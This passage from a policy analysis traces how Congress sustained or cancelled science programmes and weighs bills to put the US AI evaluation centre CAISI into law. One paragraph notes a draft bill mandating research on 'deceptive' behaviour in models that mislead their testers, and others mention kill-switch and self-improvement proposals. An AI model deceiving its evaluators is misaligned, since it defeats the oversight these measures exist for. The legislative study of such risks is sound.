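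The early growth probably helped by creating a constituency. Grants went to universities and hospitals around the country, whose staff then had a reason to object to cuts, and almost every voter knows someone with one of the diseases. This also meant that speaking up for cancer research made a politician popular, so Hill's and Fogarty's speeches, unlike Houghton's support, were weak evidence of personal sacrifice. But when supporting a cause makes politicians popular, it is easy to find new champions after the old ones leave.

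### The Superconducting Super Collider

A legislator with power over appropriations can't always save a programme. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that would have been the world's largest, even though its chief defender chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded it. He was J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat. Both Texas senators also backed the project, as did Presidents Bush and Clinton, though Clinton pushed less hard.

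In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the collider. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 29 to 0 for a spending bill that included the project's full $640 million, and Johnston told reporters that he had gone "from hopeful to optimistic", according to AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993). A week later the full Senate voted 57 to 42 against cancelling the project, though opponents had gained ten votes since the previous year, according to AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993). The conference committee kept the full funding. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to end the project.

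Two days later the conferees gave in. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that the $640 million for construction would instead pay for closing the project down, and that about 15,000 jobs would be lost. By then the government had spent about $2 billion. Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reports that the final bill passed the Senate by 89 to 11, so most of the senators who had voted to save the collider four weeks earlier voted for a bill that killed it.

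The unanimous committee vote, four weeks before the collider's defeat, was weak evidence of support for the project. The vote was on a whole energy and water bill, and nobody on the committee had tried to remove the collider from it, so a senator could vote yes without choosing between the collider and anything else.

The appropriators' power may even have backfired. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), an early account of why the collider was cancelled, lists among the reasons that the project's supporters had kept House critics out of the conference. This let Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who led the opposition, tell his colleagues that the issue was whether a small group of conferees could overrule the whole House. Even members with no strong view about particle physics felt strongly about that issue.

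The collider would have lost heavily even without the votes of first-term members, though many people at the time blamed its defeat on the newcomers elected in 1992, who had promised to cut spending. According to the same account, 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted (72%) opposed the collider, but the totals show that about 64% of the other members did too.

The collider also had faults that no champion could have argued away. Its estimated price had risen from a little over $4 billion to nearly $11 billion, government auditors had criticised its accounts, and foreign partners had contributed little. The international space station had many of the same problems, but Congress kept it. The House did so by a single vote in the same week as the June vote on the collider, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) report *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993),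 and the Senate followed in September by 59 to 40. The AIP attributed the difference to jobs. The station supported far more of them, spread over many more states. Texans cared intensely about the collider, but most members of the House had no Texan constituents. The station could easily have lost the House vote, though, and we might then have explained its failure as inevitable.

### NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence

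The fourth programme was far smaller. In 1975, NASA began funding studies of how to search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The search uses radio telescopes to look for signals that no natural source would produce. Stephen Garber's political history of the programme, a chapter in NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015), shows how often one well-placed person decided its fate.

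Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence one of his mocking awards for wasteful spending in 1978, and in 1981 he persuaded Congress to cut off its money. The astronomer Carl Sagan then met him and convinced him that the science was sound. Proxmire dropped his opposition, and Congress restored the funding for fiscal 1983. In 1992 the House voted to remove the programme's $13.5 million from an authorization bill, after John Duncan of Tennessee had called it a "ridiculous luxury". The Scientist's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* quotes congressional staff who said that jokes about little green men were an easy way for members to get their names into print. Three of the four committees involved also tried to cancel the programme that year. The Senate's appropriators saved it, partly because of Jake Garn,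 a Utah Republican who had flown on the Space Shuttle and spoke about the search in terms of his religious faith.

The full survey began on 12 October 1992 and was planned to last ten years and cost about $100 million. Garn retired from the Senate less than three months later. On 22 September 1993 Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, offered a last-minute amendment to end the programme. Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA, spoke against it, as did Phil Gramm, a Republican, and Jay Rockefeller, another Democrat, but the amendment passed by 77 to 23. The programme accounted for $12.3 million of an $87 billion bill.

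NASA's scientists had tried for more than a year to meet Bryan, and might have won him over as Sagan had won over Proxmire. He refused, except for one offer at such short notice that nobody from the agency could come. The National Academy of Sciences had endorsed the research in 1982 and again in 1991, but this made no difference to Bryan, who didn't want to discuss the science.

Garber traces the defeat to the programme's small size and thrift. Its engineers built much of their own equipment, so no aerospace company had a large contract to protect. Biologists and astronomers each regarded it as somebody else's field. NASA had just fought hard for the space station and had little influence left to use on a small project. As far as anyone can tell, Mikulski defended the programme as sincerely as Garn had, and her position was stronger. But Garn had needed only a few votes in a subcommittee,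 while Mikulski had to win a vote of the full Senate in a year when members were looking for things to cut.

The search continued with private money. The SETI Institute, a non-profit that had worked for NASA, raised $4.4 million within three months, with Hewlett-Packard's founders, William Hewlett and David Packard, among the largest donors, according to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*. The institute had to drop the survey of the whole sky, but it eventually raised $7.5 million to continue the search of individual stars until mid-1995, and kept that search going until 2004 as Project Phoenix.

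Rescue by donors weakened one argument for public funding. Supporters had argued that nobody would do this research if Congress didn't pay for it, and a former Senate staff member later cited Project Phoenix to Garber as proof that they were wrong. Public money did not return for a long time. Many years later, an advocate of the research complained in a Scientific American opinion piece, *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, that NASA still had no such programme and did not invite proposals for one.

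### How often agencies and programmes end

These four cases don't show how common such endings are among the many federal agencies and programmes. Political scientists long thought these endings were rare. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. Bimber also treated the outright closure of an agency as unusual. But Kaufman compared only two dates, so his method misses every organisation that began and ended between them.

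David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by listing the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and following each one from its start. He found that 62% had ended. A low annual risk can produce a total that high, since closing 4% of the surviving agencies every year would eliminate about 62% within 24 years. Lewis then examined what affected a surviving agency's risk of ending in a given year. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because agencies were more likely to end once their opponents had come to power.

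An agency can outlive many of its programmes, as NASA outlived its search for signals. *After Enactment*, by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010), therefore follows programmes rather than agencies. It covers federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and finds that later Congresses often cut or ended them. A programme was more at risk the more the party balance in the current Congress differed from that in the Congress that had enacted it.

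OTA fits this pattern closely. A Democratic Congress created it, and the first fully Republican Congress in 40 years closed it. The 1993 cancellations don't fit, because Democrats controlled both chambers that year, as they had for most of the two programmes' lives. NIH came through the 1994 election with a larger budget. These cases are consistent with the statistics, which describe average risks, but they show that the same party's return to power doesn't guarantee a programme's survival. The finding is also hard to apply to CAISI, since no Congress has passed a law creating it.

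The numbers also depend on what a researcher counts as the end of a programme. A study that counted only closures would record CAISI as surviving, regardless of what had happened to its mission and research.

### What separated the survivor from the casualties

| Programme | Threat | Position of the spending committees | Who stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Closure, 1995 | Chairs in both chambers opposed it | About 200 staff; the committees that used its reports | Closed; statute still in force |
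| NIH | Low budget requests, 1950s | Chairs in both chambers championed it | Patients, universities and hospitals nationwide | More than $1 billion a year by 1966 |
| Super Collider | Cancellation, 1993 | Senate chair championed it; conferees first funded it in full | About 15,000 workers; Texas; physicists | Cancelled after $2 billion |
| SETI | Cancellation, 1993 | Senate chair defended it | A small research team and few contractors | Private money continued part of it |

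Several reassuring signs did not distinguish NIH from the other programmes. OTA had a statute and a bipartisan board, the collider had a unanimous committee vote only weeks before its end, and SETI had the approval of the National Academy of Sciences. Personal courage did not distinguish NIH either, since Houghton took a bigger risk for OTA than Hill or Fogarty needed to take for NIH.

NIH was the only one of the four with both friendly appropriators in each chamber and beneficiaries in nearly every district. Support didn't last for programmes that had only one of these. Johnston could put the collider into a bill, but he couldn't win a House majority for it. SETI survived in 1992 with almost no constituency because Garn was on the right subcommittee, and it was cancelled in the first budget after he left. A single well-placed champion can protect a small programme for a year or two, which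 is valuable, but someone has to use that time to recruit more supporters.

A small budget does not necessarily protect a programme either. OTA and SETI cost so little that closing them made no visible difference to the deficit, but their small size was part of their appeal as targets. Members wanted a cut they could announce at home without hurting anyone who would remember it at the next election.

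Four cases can't prove any of this. These four are well known partly because three of them ended dramatically, whereas obscure programmes that Congress renews every year rarely have their histories written. Many such programmes presumably have no powerful supporters and no constituency, and survive because nobody has thought of attacking them. OTA lasted more than 20 years in roughly that condition. If we could count all the programmes like this, the lack of a constituency might look much less dangerous than it does here.

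NIH also differed from the other three in several ways that could each account for some of its success. It was larger, its results were easier to explain, its great growth came in a prosperous period, and Hill and Fogarty faced the threat of a smaller increase rather than abolition. The fairest comparison is probably between OTA and NIH in 1995 and 1996, when both faced the same Congress, but by then NIH had spent half a century building support. We can't know how it would have fared against that Congress as a three-year-old office with a budget of a few million dollars.

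## Caucuses, task forces and select committees

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though twelve legislators from both parties sat on its board. Since 2017, members of Congress have formed at least six groups on AI, all with less formal authority than that board had. Some senators now want a stronger group. The groups formed so far are of three main kinds.

| Body | Who creates it | What a member gives up | What it can do |
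|---|---|---|---|
| Informal caucus | Any members who want one | Almost nothing, except for the co-chairs, who lend staff | Hold briefings, write letters, endorse bills |
| Leadership task force | Party leaders, who pick the members | Months of meetings | Write a report, after which it normally dissolves |
| Select committee | A vote of the chamber | Time, and sometimes the goodwill of other committees' chairs | Hire staff and hold hearings; sometimes issue subpoenas or write bills |

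House members have hundreds of informal caucuses to choose from, including one for bourbon and one for bicycles. Each has to register again in every new Congress. (Confusingly, "caucus" also means all of one party's members in a chamber. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, became chair-elect of the House Democratic Caucus on 18 November 2026. That is the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, and it has real power.)

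Nils Ringe, Jennifer Victor and Christopher Carman studied informal groups in Congress and the European Parliament for *Bridging the Information Gap* (2013). They concluded that busy legislators join these groups, which have no formal power, to get information. A caucus brings together members who would otherwise seldom meet, because they belong to different parties or committees. These acquaintances know things that a member's close allies don't. A member who merely wants to understand what colleagues are saying about AI therefore has a good reason to join an AI caucus, whether or not they care about safety research.

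### The AI caucuses

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the House's AI caucus in 2017. They aimed to inform colleagues about AI's economic and social effects and help Americans benefit from it, with no particular emphasis on safety. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, started a Senate caucus in 2019. Both caucuses continued under new chairs after Delaney, Olson and Portman left Congress. Their survival is weaker evidence of durable support than a research programme's would be, because a caucus has no budget to defend and nobody gains anything by attacking it.

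The first congressional caucus specifically for AI safety is only weeks old. Whitesides's office announced the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Its co-chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Including them, it started with 29 of the House's 435 members, eight of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Joining probably carried a small risk for them, but three of the eight represent Utah, which has only four House seats, so their decisions may not have been independent.

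The caucus has five stated aims: to promote safety legislation, respond quickly to AI incidents, keep congressional offices informed, raise public awareness, and shape Congress's agenda. None of them mentions CAISI, public research or money, so the list would get four noes under the coding rule for texts. The caucus's members may well support safety research, but they have signed up only for better briefings and legislation on "guardrails".

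The caucus also promises a role for members who don't sit on the committees responsible for AI, which is the kind of bridging that Ringe and his colleagues describe. But this means many of its members will have no direct control over a research programme's legislation or funding.

We can't yet infer much from a member's absence from the caucus, because we don't know how many of the other 406 members the founders asked to join. The caucus will have to register again in January, only about six weeks after its launch. The membership list will be more informative once everyone has had a chance to join and the summer's cyberattacks are further in the past.

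Older caucuses have taken up AI safety too. In September 2026, while President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping, the co-chairs and AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to urge him to seek closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. The letter is more specific than a speech about "responsible AI", but it asked for diplomacy, and the signatories gave up nothing to send it.

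### Two reports from Congress

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group in 2023 with Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. It held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" and published a roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap's best-known proposal was to raise non-defence spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year, though the Associated Press has since described this as $32 billion over three years. The senators listed testing at NIST and the new AI Safety Institute among the things to fund, but gave no separate amount for either.

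Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the forums gave technology executives privileged access and led to a report about funding that hardly mentioned guardrails. They have long campaigned for regulation, and a report about funding is not bad for a research programme. But the secrecy makes champions hard to identify, because without a full public record we can't tell whether any senator argued for safety research when the executives wanted something else.

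The House's version was larger and more formal. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each appointed twelve members to a task force on AI. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office, states that they chose people from the main committees responsible for the subject. Jay Obernolte was chair and Lieu was co-chair. Task force seats were scarcer than places in a caucus and took up more time, but who got one depended on the leaders' wish for balance as well as the member's own interest.

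The task force reported in December 2024, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). No chapter is devoted to AI safety. The closest covers research, development and standards, and others cover subjects such as farming, small business and intellectual property. Counting chapters is a crude measure, since a chapter on national security can also deal with dangerous capabilities, but it shows that a member could endorse the whole report while caring only about, say, copyright.

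NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* predicted that quick action was unlikely, and Obernolte said at the time that the task force's future was unclear. The task force did not continue into the next Congress. On 27 April 2026, sixteen months after the House report, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals that seek to act on many of the report's recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office. If each proposal addressed a different recommendation, the bill would cover about a quarter of the 89, but the true share could be higher or lower because one proposal may address several recommendations and several proposals may address the same one.

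The bill aims partly to improve standards and evaluation, but its sponsors present these mainly as a way to compete. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) describes an opening section on NIST's role in setting standards that would let American systems operate and compete worldwide, followed by pilot programmes, prize competitions and government procurement. The bill mostly supports AI development, with some support for evaluation.

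The bill had not left committee by September, partly because it is so broad. The official record, GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to seven committees, each of which can delay the parts that concern it. A broad package is easy to praise because it contains something for everyone, but that also means many people can hold it up.

LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists five sponsors: Lieu, Obernolte, Whitesides, Josh Gottheimer and Deborah Ross. Only Lieu and Obernolte served on the task force. Twenty-two of its 24 members returned to the House in January 2025, so 20 of them had not sponsored the main bill based on their own report. Some may have sponsored one of the smaller bills inside it, and Lieu and Obernolte may not have asked for many cosponsors. Even so, appointment to the task force was a poor guide to who would do the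 work afterwards.

Only eight of the 22 former task force members who returned are in the new safety caucus: six of the eleven Democrats and two of the eleven Republicans, Obernolte and Ben Cline of Virginia. The party gap might reflect a difference in commitment, or Republicans might have been less willing to join a group with "safety" in its name while their own president was resisting regulation.

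The two leaders have since put much of their effort into regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill by Lieu and Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful systems. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan combines regulation with a statute for CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft to bipartisan legislation that grew out of the task force. Of these proposals that followed the task force's report, only the CAISI statute clearly leads to a public research body.

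### A Democratic commission and a possible select committee

In December 2025 Jeffries set up a House Democratic commission on AI and the "innovation economy". Its leaders included Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, along with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. A one-party commission can't show that support will survive a change of party, but this one gave future committee chairs a year to prepare for power. All of these leaders except Pallone also joined the safety caucus, so the two groups partly reflect the interest of the same few people.

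Some senators want a body with more authority. In September 2026 Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated body to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea in a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the new Senate majority. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* reports that Hickenlooper had not yet endorsed either candidate.

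A senator's endorsement in a leadership contest is scarce, and Hickenlooper could have tried to exchange it for something that helped only Colorado, so his letter is better evidence of commitment than most letters. But it is evidence of commitment to AI safety in general. In the text that Hickenlooper's office (2026) released, he asked for a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", meaning testing by outside organisations, and for rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He did not mention CAISI or propose a budget for public research. He wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party that Americans trust, which gives Republicans little reason to keep it if they win the Senate back.

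The idea has met resistance from committee leaders. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the plan. Van Hollen supported it, but he lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Schumer, who has not said whether he supports it. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a similar panel. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against the plan to protect their jurisdictions.

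Chairs of standing committees object to select committees partly out of self-interest, but a select committee can do little to protect a programme. In 2007 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, created one on energy and global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new committee could hold hearings and publish reports but not write legislation. Republicans closed it when they took the House in 2011. Democrats created another climate committee with the same limits in 2019, and Republicans closed it when they retook the House in 2023.

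CAISI also doesn't need a select committee to coordinate its legislation. A package that has to pass through seven committees might benefit from that coordination, but the narrow bill on CAISI mainly needs the two committees that already handle NIST. A select committee could draw attention to the centre and question the officials who run it. However, the centre might be worse off if the select committee also antagonised the two chairs who control the centre's legislation.

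### Members who also hold the right committee seat

Group membership becomes informative when a member uses a seat on a standing committee to act on the group's recommendations. Obernolte is the clearest example, because he sits on the Science Committee, which approved his CAISI bill in June. Young, from Schumer's working group, did something similar on the Senate Commerce Committee with the bill he and Maria Cantwell sponsored. Most of what we know about the two men's commitment comes from these bills, and their group membership adds little.

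Membership still helps identify whom to watch. Lofgren, a founding member of the safety caucus, is about to chair House Science and will decide which bills about NIST get a markup. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, she named AI, quantum technology and fusion as priorities, though she expected politics to make AI the "tricker" [sic] subject. She also wants laws to specify in more detail how agencies spend their money, because the administration has been withholding some of it. CAISI, whose funding is "up to $10 million", would benefit from such wording.

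Cantwell, who is likely to chair Senate Commerce again, has less need for a new group to promote her ideas. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan for NIST to write safety standards and for government and independent experts to test advanced systems continuously. The plan is mainly regulatory, but it would give public evaluators a permanent role.

Both women will soon have to choose which bills get their committees' limited time. If Lofgren schedules a bill on CAISI early in 2027, ahead of easier ones on quantum technology and fusion, that will be much stronger evidence of her support than her caucus membership. If the bill is still waiting a year later, with no obvious obstacle outside the committee, we should conclude that her membership meant little for CAISI.

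## Bills to put the US institute into law

Lofgren and Cantwell can build on at least six texts that members of Congress have written since 2024 to give CAISI a basis in law. Committees have approved three of them, but none appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The texts differ considerably in what they would require the government to do, so a legislator who wants to "codify CAISI" may mean a research body or little more than an office that writes voluntary standards.

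### What a statute adds

A current authorization is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a programme running. Each year the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, lists programmes that still receive money after their authorization has expired. For fiscal 2024 Congress gave such programmes more than $500 billion, much of it for veterans' medical care, whose authorization expired in the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment has had no money since 1995, although its statute is still in force.

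A statute can still make the budget fight easier. House rules let a member object to spending that no law has authorized, although House leaders usually waive the rule. An authorized sum also gives the programme's supporters a figure to ask for, but that figure acts as a ceiling too. With an authorization of $20 million a year, CAISI would find it harder to ask for $80 million, which is roughly what its British counterpart gets if the AP's comparison of the two budgets is right.

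The greater benefit of a statute is that it limits the executive. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the furthest along of the bills, and a rough test of that benefit is whether it would have prevented CAISI's troubles in 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the text that members considered at the June markup.

The bill would have prevented some of this by placing the centre in NIST and fixing its name, so that a presidential order could not move or rename it. The Commerce Department could study moving it elsewhere in the department, but would have to send the study to Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was still testing models but had only a marginal part in the administration's decisions to restrict exports of two Anthropic models and to delay one from OpenAI.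 The bill would help address this complaint by requiring any White House process on AI policy to include the centre's director. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, though nobody would have to act on them.

The bill would have changed nothing else. The department would have three months to appoint a director, but could still remove one after four days, as the White House did in April. In June, the month the committee took up the bill, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The bill would leave that decision with the administration, because under the heading "Optional publication" the director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to.

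The bill would make the centre's mission more secure, but only as far as the text defines it. The director "shall" evaluate both American systems and those of foreign adversaries, and must run a research programme on measuring what AI systems can and cannot do. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, appears once, in a list of subjects on which the centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards. The word "safety" does not appear. The centre, the White House science office, intelligence officials and others would together define which systems the law covers. An administration that cared only about Chinese models could comply by testing many of those and a few American ones, but it would have to test some American models, which no statute requires at present.

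The bill would also require a yearly report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, within 90 days of the president's budget. The report would have to cover the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, and new AI capabilities that could affect national security. If an administration stripped the centre of staff or money, it would have to report this each year to the legislators best placed to object. The bill has no penalty for a late or missing report, but Congress can add one when it cares enough about a requirement. For example, the Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

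### What the six texts would create

According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the first Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted. In September of that year, the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a centre for AI evaluation at NIST. Both bills died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The main section of the House bill's successor, H.R. 9363, still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability".

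Members wrote four more texts in the first half of 2026.

| Text | Centre's mission | Main research functions | Sum authorized | Centre's legal basis ends | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 (February) | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Testing methods; adversarial testing; safeguards against weapons uses | None in the centre's section | No end date | Referred to Senate Commerce |
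| American Leadership in AI Act (April) | US leadership in research on reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Measurement research; research on reducing safety risks | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | After 6 years | Referred to seven House committees |
| Great American AI Act (June) | US leadership, including in robustness and interpretability; reduce national security risks | Evaluations; studies of capabilities and risks; analysis of company audits | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | After 3 years | Discussion draft |
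| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (June) | Measure risks, help share information on them, support US leadership | Evaluations; measurement research | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | After 5 years | Approved by House Science |

The Senate bill has the weakest mission and the longest life. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists 17 functions for the centre, ranging from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, to listing occupations for which the country should train more workers. The research closest to AI safety is in another section, which would have NIST and the Energy Department run a joint testing programme. It would prioritise dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and end after seven years. A senator could support all of these provisions purely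 as industrial policy.

Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act is the only one of the four bills that includes the word "safety" in the centre's mission. The text that Lieu's office published would require NIST to support research that assesses and reduces safety risks "across several timescales". The bill would also require a confidential way for staff and outsiders to report breaches of scientific integrity, which could be useful if officials suppressed findings for political reasons. But it authorizes money for only one year and makes the creation of the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST could legally not create it if Congress provided no money.

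The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to naming the technical problems that safety researchers work on. It defines interpretability to include finding the causes of "deceptive" behaviour in a model. That would give the centre a clear mandate to study whether models mislead the people testing them, which the other texts would allow but do not mention. However, 18 of the 27 duties it lists, including the one about occupations, repeat the Senate bill's provisions almost word for word. The copying suggests that the two chambers could agree on a text fairly easily, but it also means that we can't treat each of those duties as a separate sign of what the House sponsors care about.

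The draft's $100 million a year would have to cover both research and new regulatory work, such as licensing the private organisations that would audit AI developers. The draft doesn't divide the sum between the two, so research might get most of it or very little.

An authorization normally provides no money, but the draft would let the centre charge fees to the auditors and to large developers, and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. This would protect the centre from a hostile appropriations committee better than any authorized sum could. However, the centre would first have to set the fees through a formal rulemaking, which can take a year or more, and the whole section would expire after three years.

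Across the four texts, the longer the centre would last, the less money the text authorizes for it. The draft would authorize $300 million in total for a centre lasting three years, H.R. 9363 would authorize $120 million for one lasting five, and Lieu's bill would authorize $10 million for one lasting six. The Senate bill sets no end date and specifies no sum for the centre. With only four texts, this may be a coincidence, but a friendly legislator choosing among them would have to trade money against duration.

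Unlike an expired funding authorization, an expiry date of this kind, called a sunset, ends the section itself, including the centre's duties, such as reporting. NIST could then keep running the centre under its general powers, as it does now, so the worst outcome would be a return to the present position. But a sunset also reverses the advantage a statute normally gives, because opponents would only have to wait for the section to expire instead of passing a law to get rid of the centre.

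H.R. 9363 also seems hastily drafted. If the president signed it on the last day of 2026, the centre's legal basis would end on 31 December 2031, three months into the last year for which the bill authorizes money. The bill also renames CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but a clause at the end still uses the old name. These slips are easy to fix and probably minor, but they suggest that the sponsors expected to revise the text before it went further.

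The coding rule for texts has four yes-or-no questions, covering function, body, amount and duration. H.R. 9363 gets four yeses, and the Senate bill gets three because it lacks an amount. Lieu's bill also gets four, although it authorizes money for only one year. All these texts are far more specific than a speech or a caucus's statement of aims, and we can be fairly sure that their sponsors want some kind of federal centre for AI evaluation. It is harder to tell from the texts how much the sponsors would give up to get it.

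### The markup of 25 June 2026

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 a week after Jay Obernolte introduced it. The vote was unanimous, but so were most of the committee's votes that day. The committee's statement after the meeting listed ten bills on AI and data centres. Roll Call reported only two dissenting votes, one against a bill on AI literacy in schools and one against a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use.

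Every committee member voted for H.R. 9363, so the vote can't help us tell the committed members from the others. It does show that by mid-2026 no Republican on the committee thought a body founded under Biden was worth voting against. The committee's statement helps explain why. It emphasised that companies would cooperate voluntarily and that the centre could not regulate, make rules or enforce anything.

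At the meeting, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the number of responsibilities the bill would give CAISI, and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit of 15 on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire outside the normal federal pay rules.

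A member who withdraws an amendment puts a request on record without making colleagues vote on it. This risks almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how hard Obernolte would fight for the money, but better evidence of what he wants. The draft that he and Lori Trahan had released three weeks earlier also had $100 million a year and no limit on experts, so he was trying to bring the smaller bill into line with it. But the draft's $100 million would also have paid for licensing auditors, which H.R. 9363 does not assign to the centre. The amendment was therefore probably a starting point for negotiation rather than an estimate of what research and testing would cost.

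The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, said that he too favoured a higher sum but wanted to authorize CAISI in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to work with the sponsors on the number. He did the sponsors a real favour by putting their week-old bill on the agenda. Nobody on the committee opposed the bill, and the authorization itself would provide no money, so he was presumably cautious because he expected someone outside the committee to object to $100 million, though he didn't say who.

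We would have learned much more from a recorded vote on the $100 million than from the unanimous vote on the bill, because it would have shown which members like the idea of a testing centre but don't want to be seen to spend five times as much on it. Withdrawing the amendment was sensible tactics for Obernolte, since it might have failed and a defeat would have been awkward for the centre's supporters later. But it left the other members' views on the money unrecorded.

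The bill then stalled. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the physics institute's tracker of science bills, lists the committee's vote as the latest action. The House can pass uncontroversial bills through a fast procedure with limited debate and a two-thirds majority, and a bill that no committee member opposed is a natural candidate for it. Nearly five months after the markup, House leaders had not used the procedure. This is only mild evidence that nobody with influence over the House's schedule considered CAISI's statute a priority, because the sponsors may have been holding the bill back to use as part of a larger deal.

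### How preemption obscures support for the centre

That larger deal would combine CAISI's statute with preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Preemption is one of the most contested questions in American AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But CAISI has hardly any declared opponents, so negotiators have a reason to keep its statute in the package, where it may attract a few votes, rather than let it pass alone.

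Much of the opposition to the draft was unrelated to the centre. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI safety bill had failed after the White House opposed it. Some signatories would probably welcome a permanent testing centre. If a member of Congress had voted against the draft because of the freeze, someone counting votes carelessly would have recorded them as an opponent of CAISI.

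Votes on a combined bill can reveal little about support for the centre, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 60% of members want the centre in law, half of all members want preemption, and the two opinions are unrelated. Four in five members vote on the package based only on preemption, and the rest based only on the centre. Then 60% of the centre's supporters vote for the package, and so do 40% of the other members. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, no better than for joining a caucus in the earlier example. A yes vote raises the probability that a member supports the centre from 60% to 69%, and a no vote lowers it only to 50%. We would have learned a good deal more from the same members' votes on a separate bill, provided that some of them were willing to vote no.

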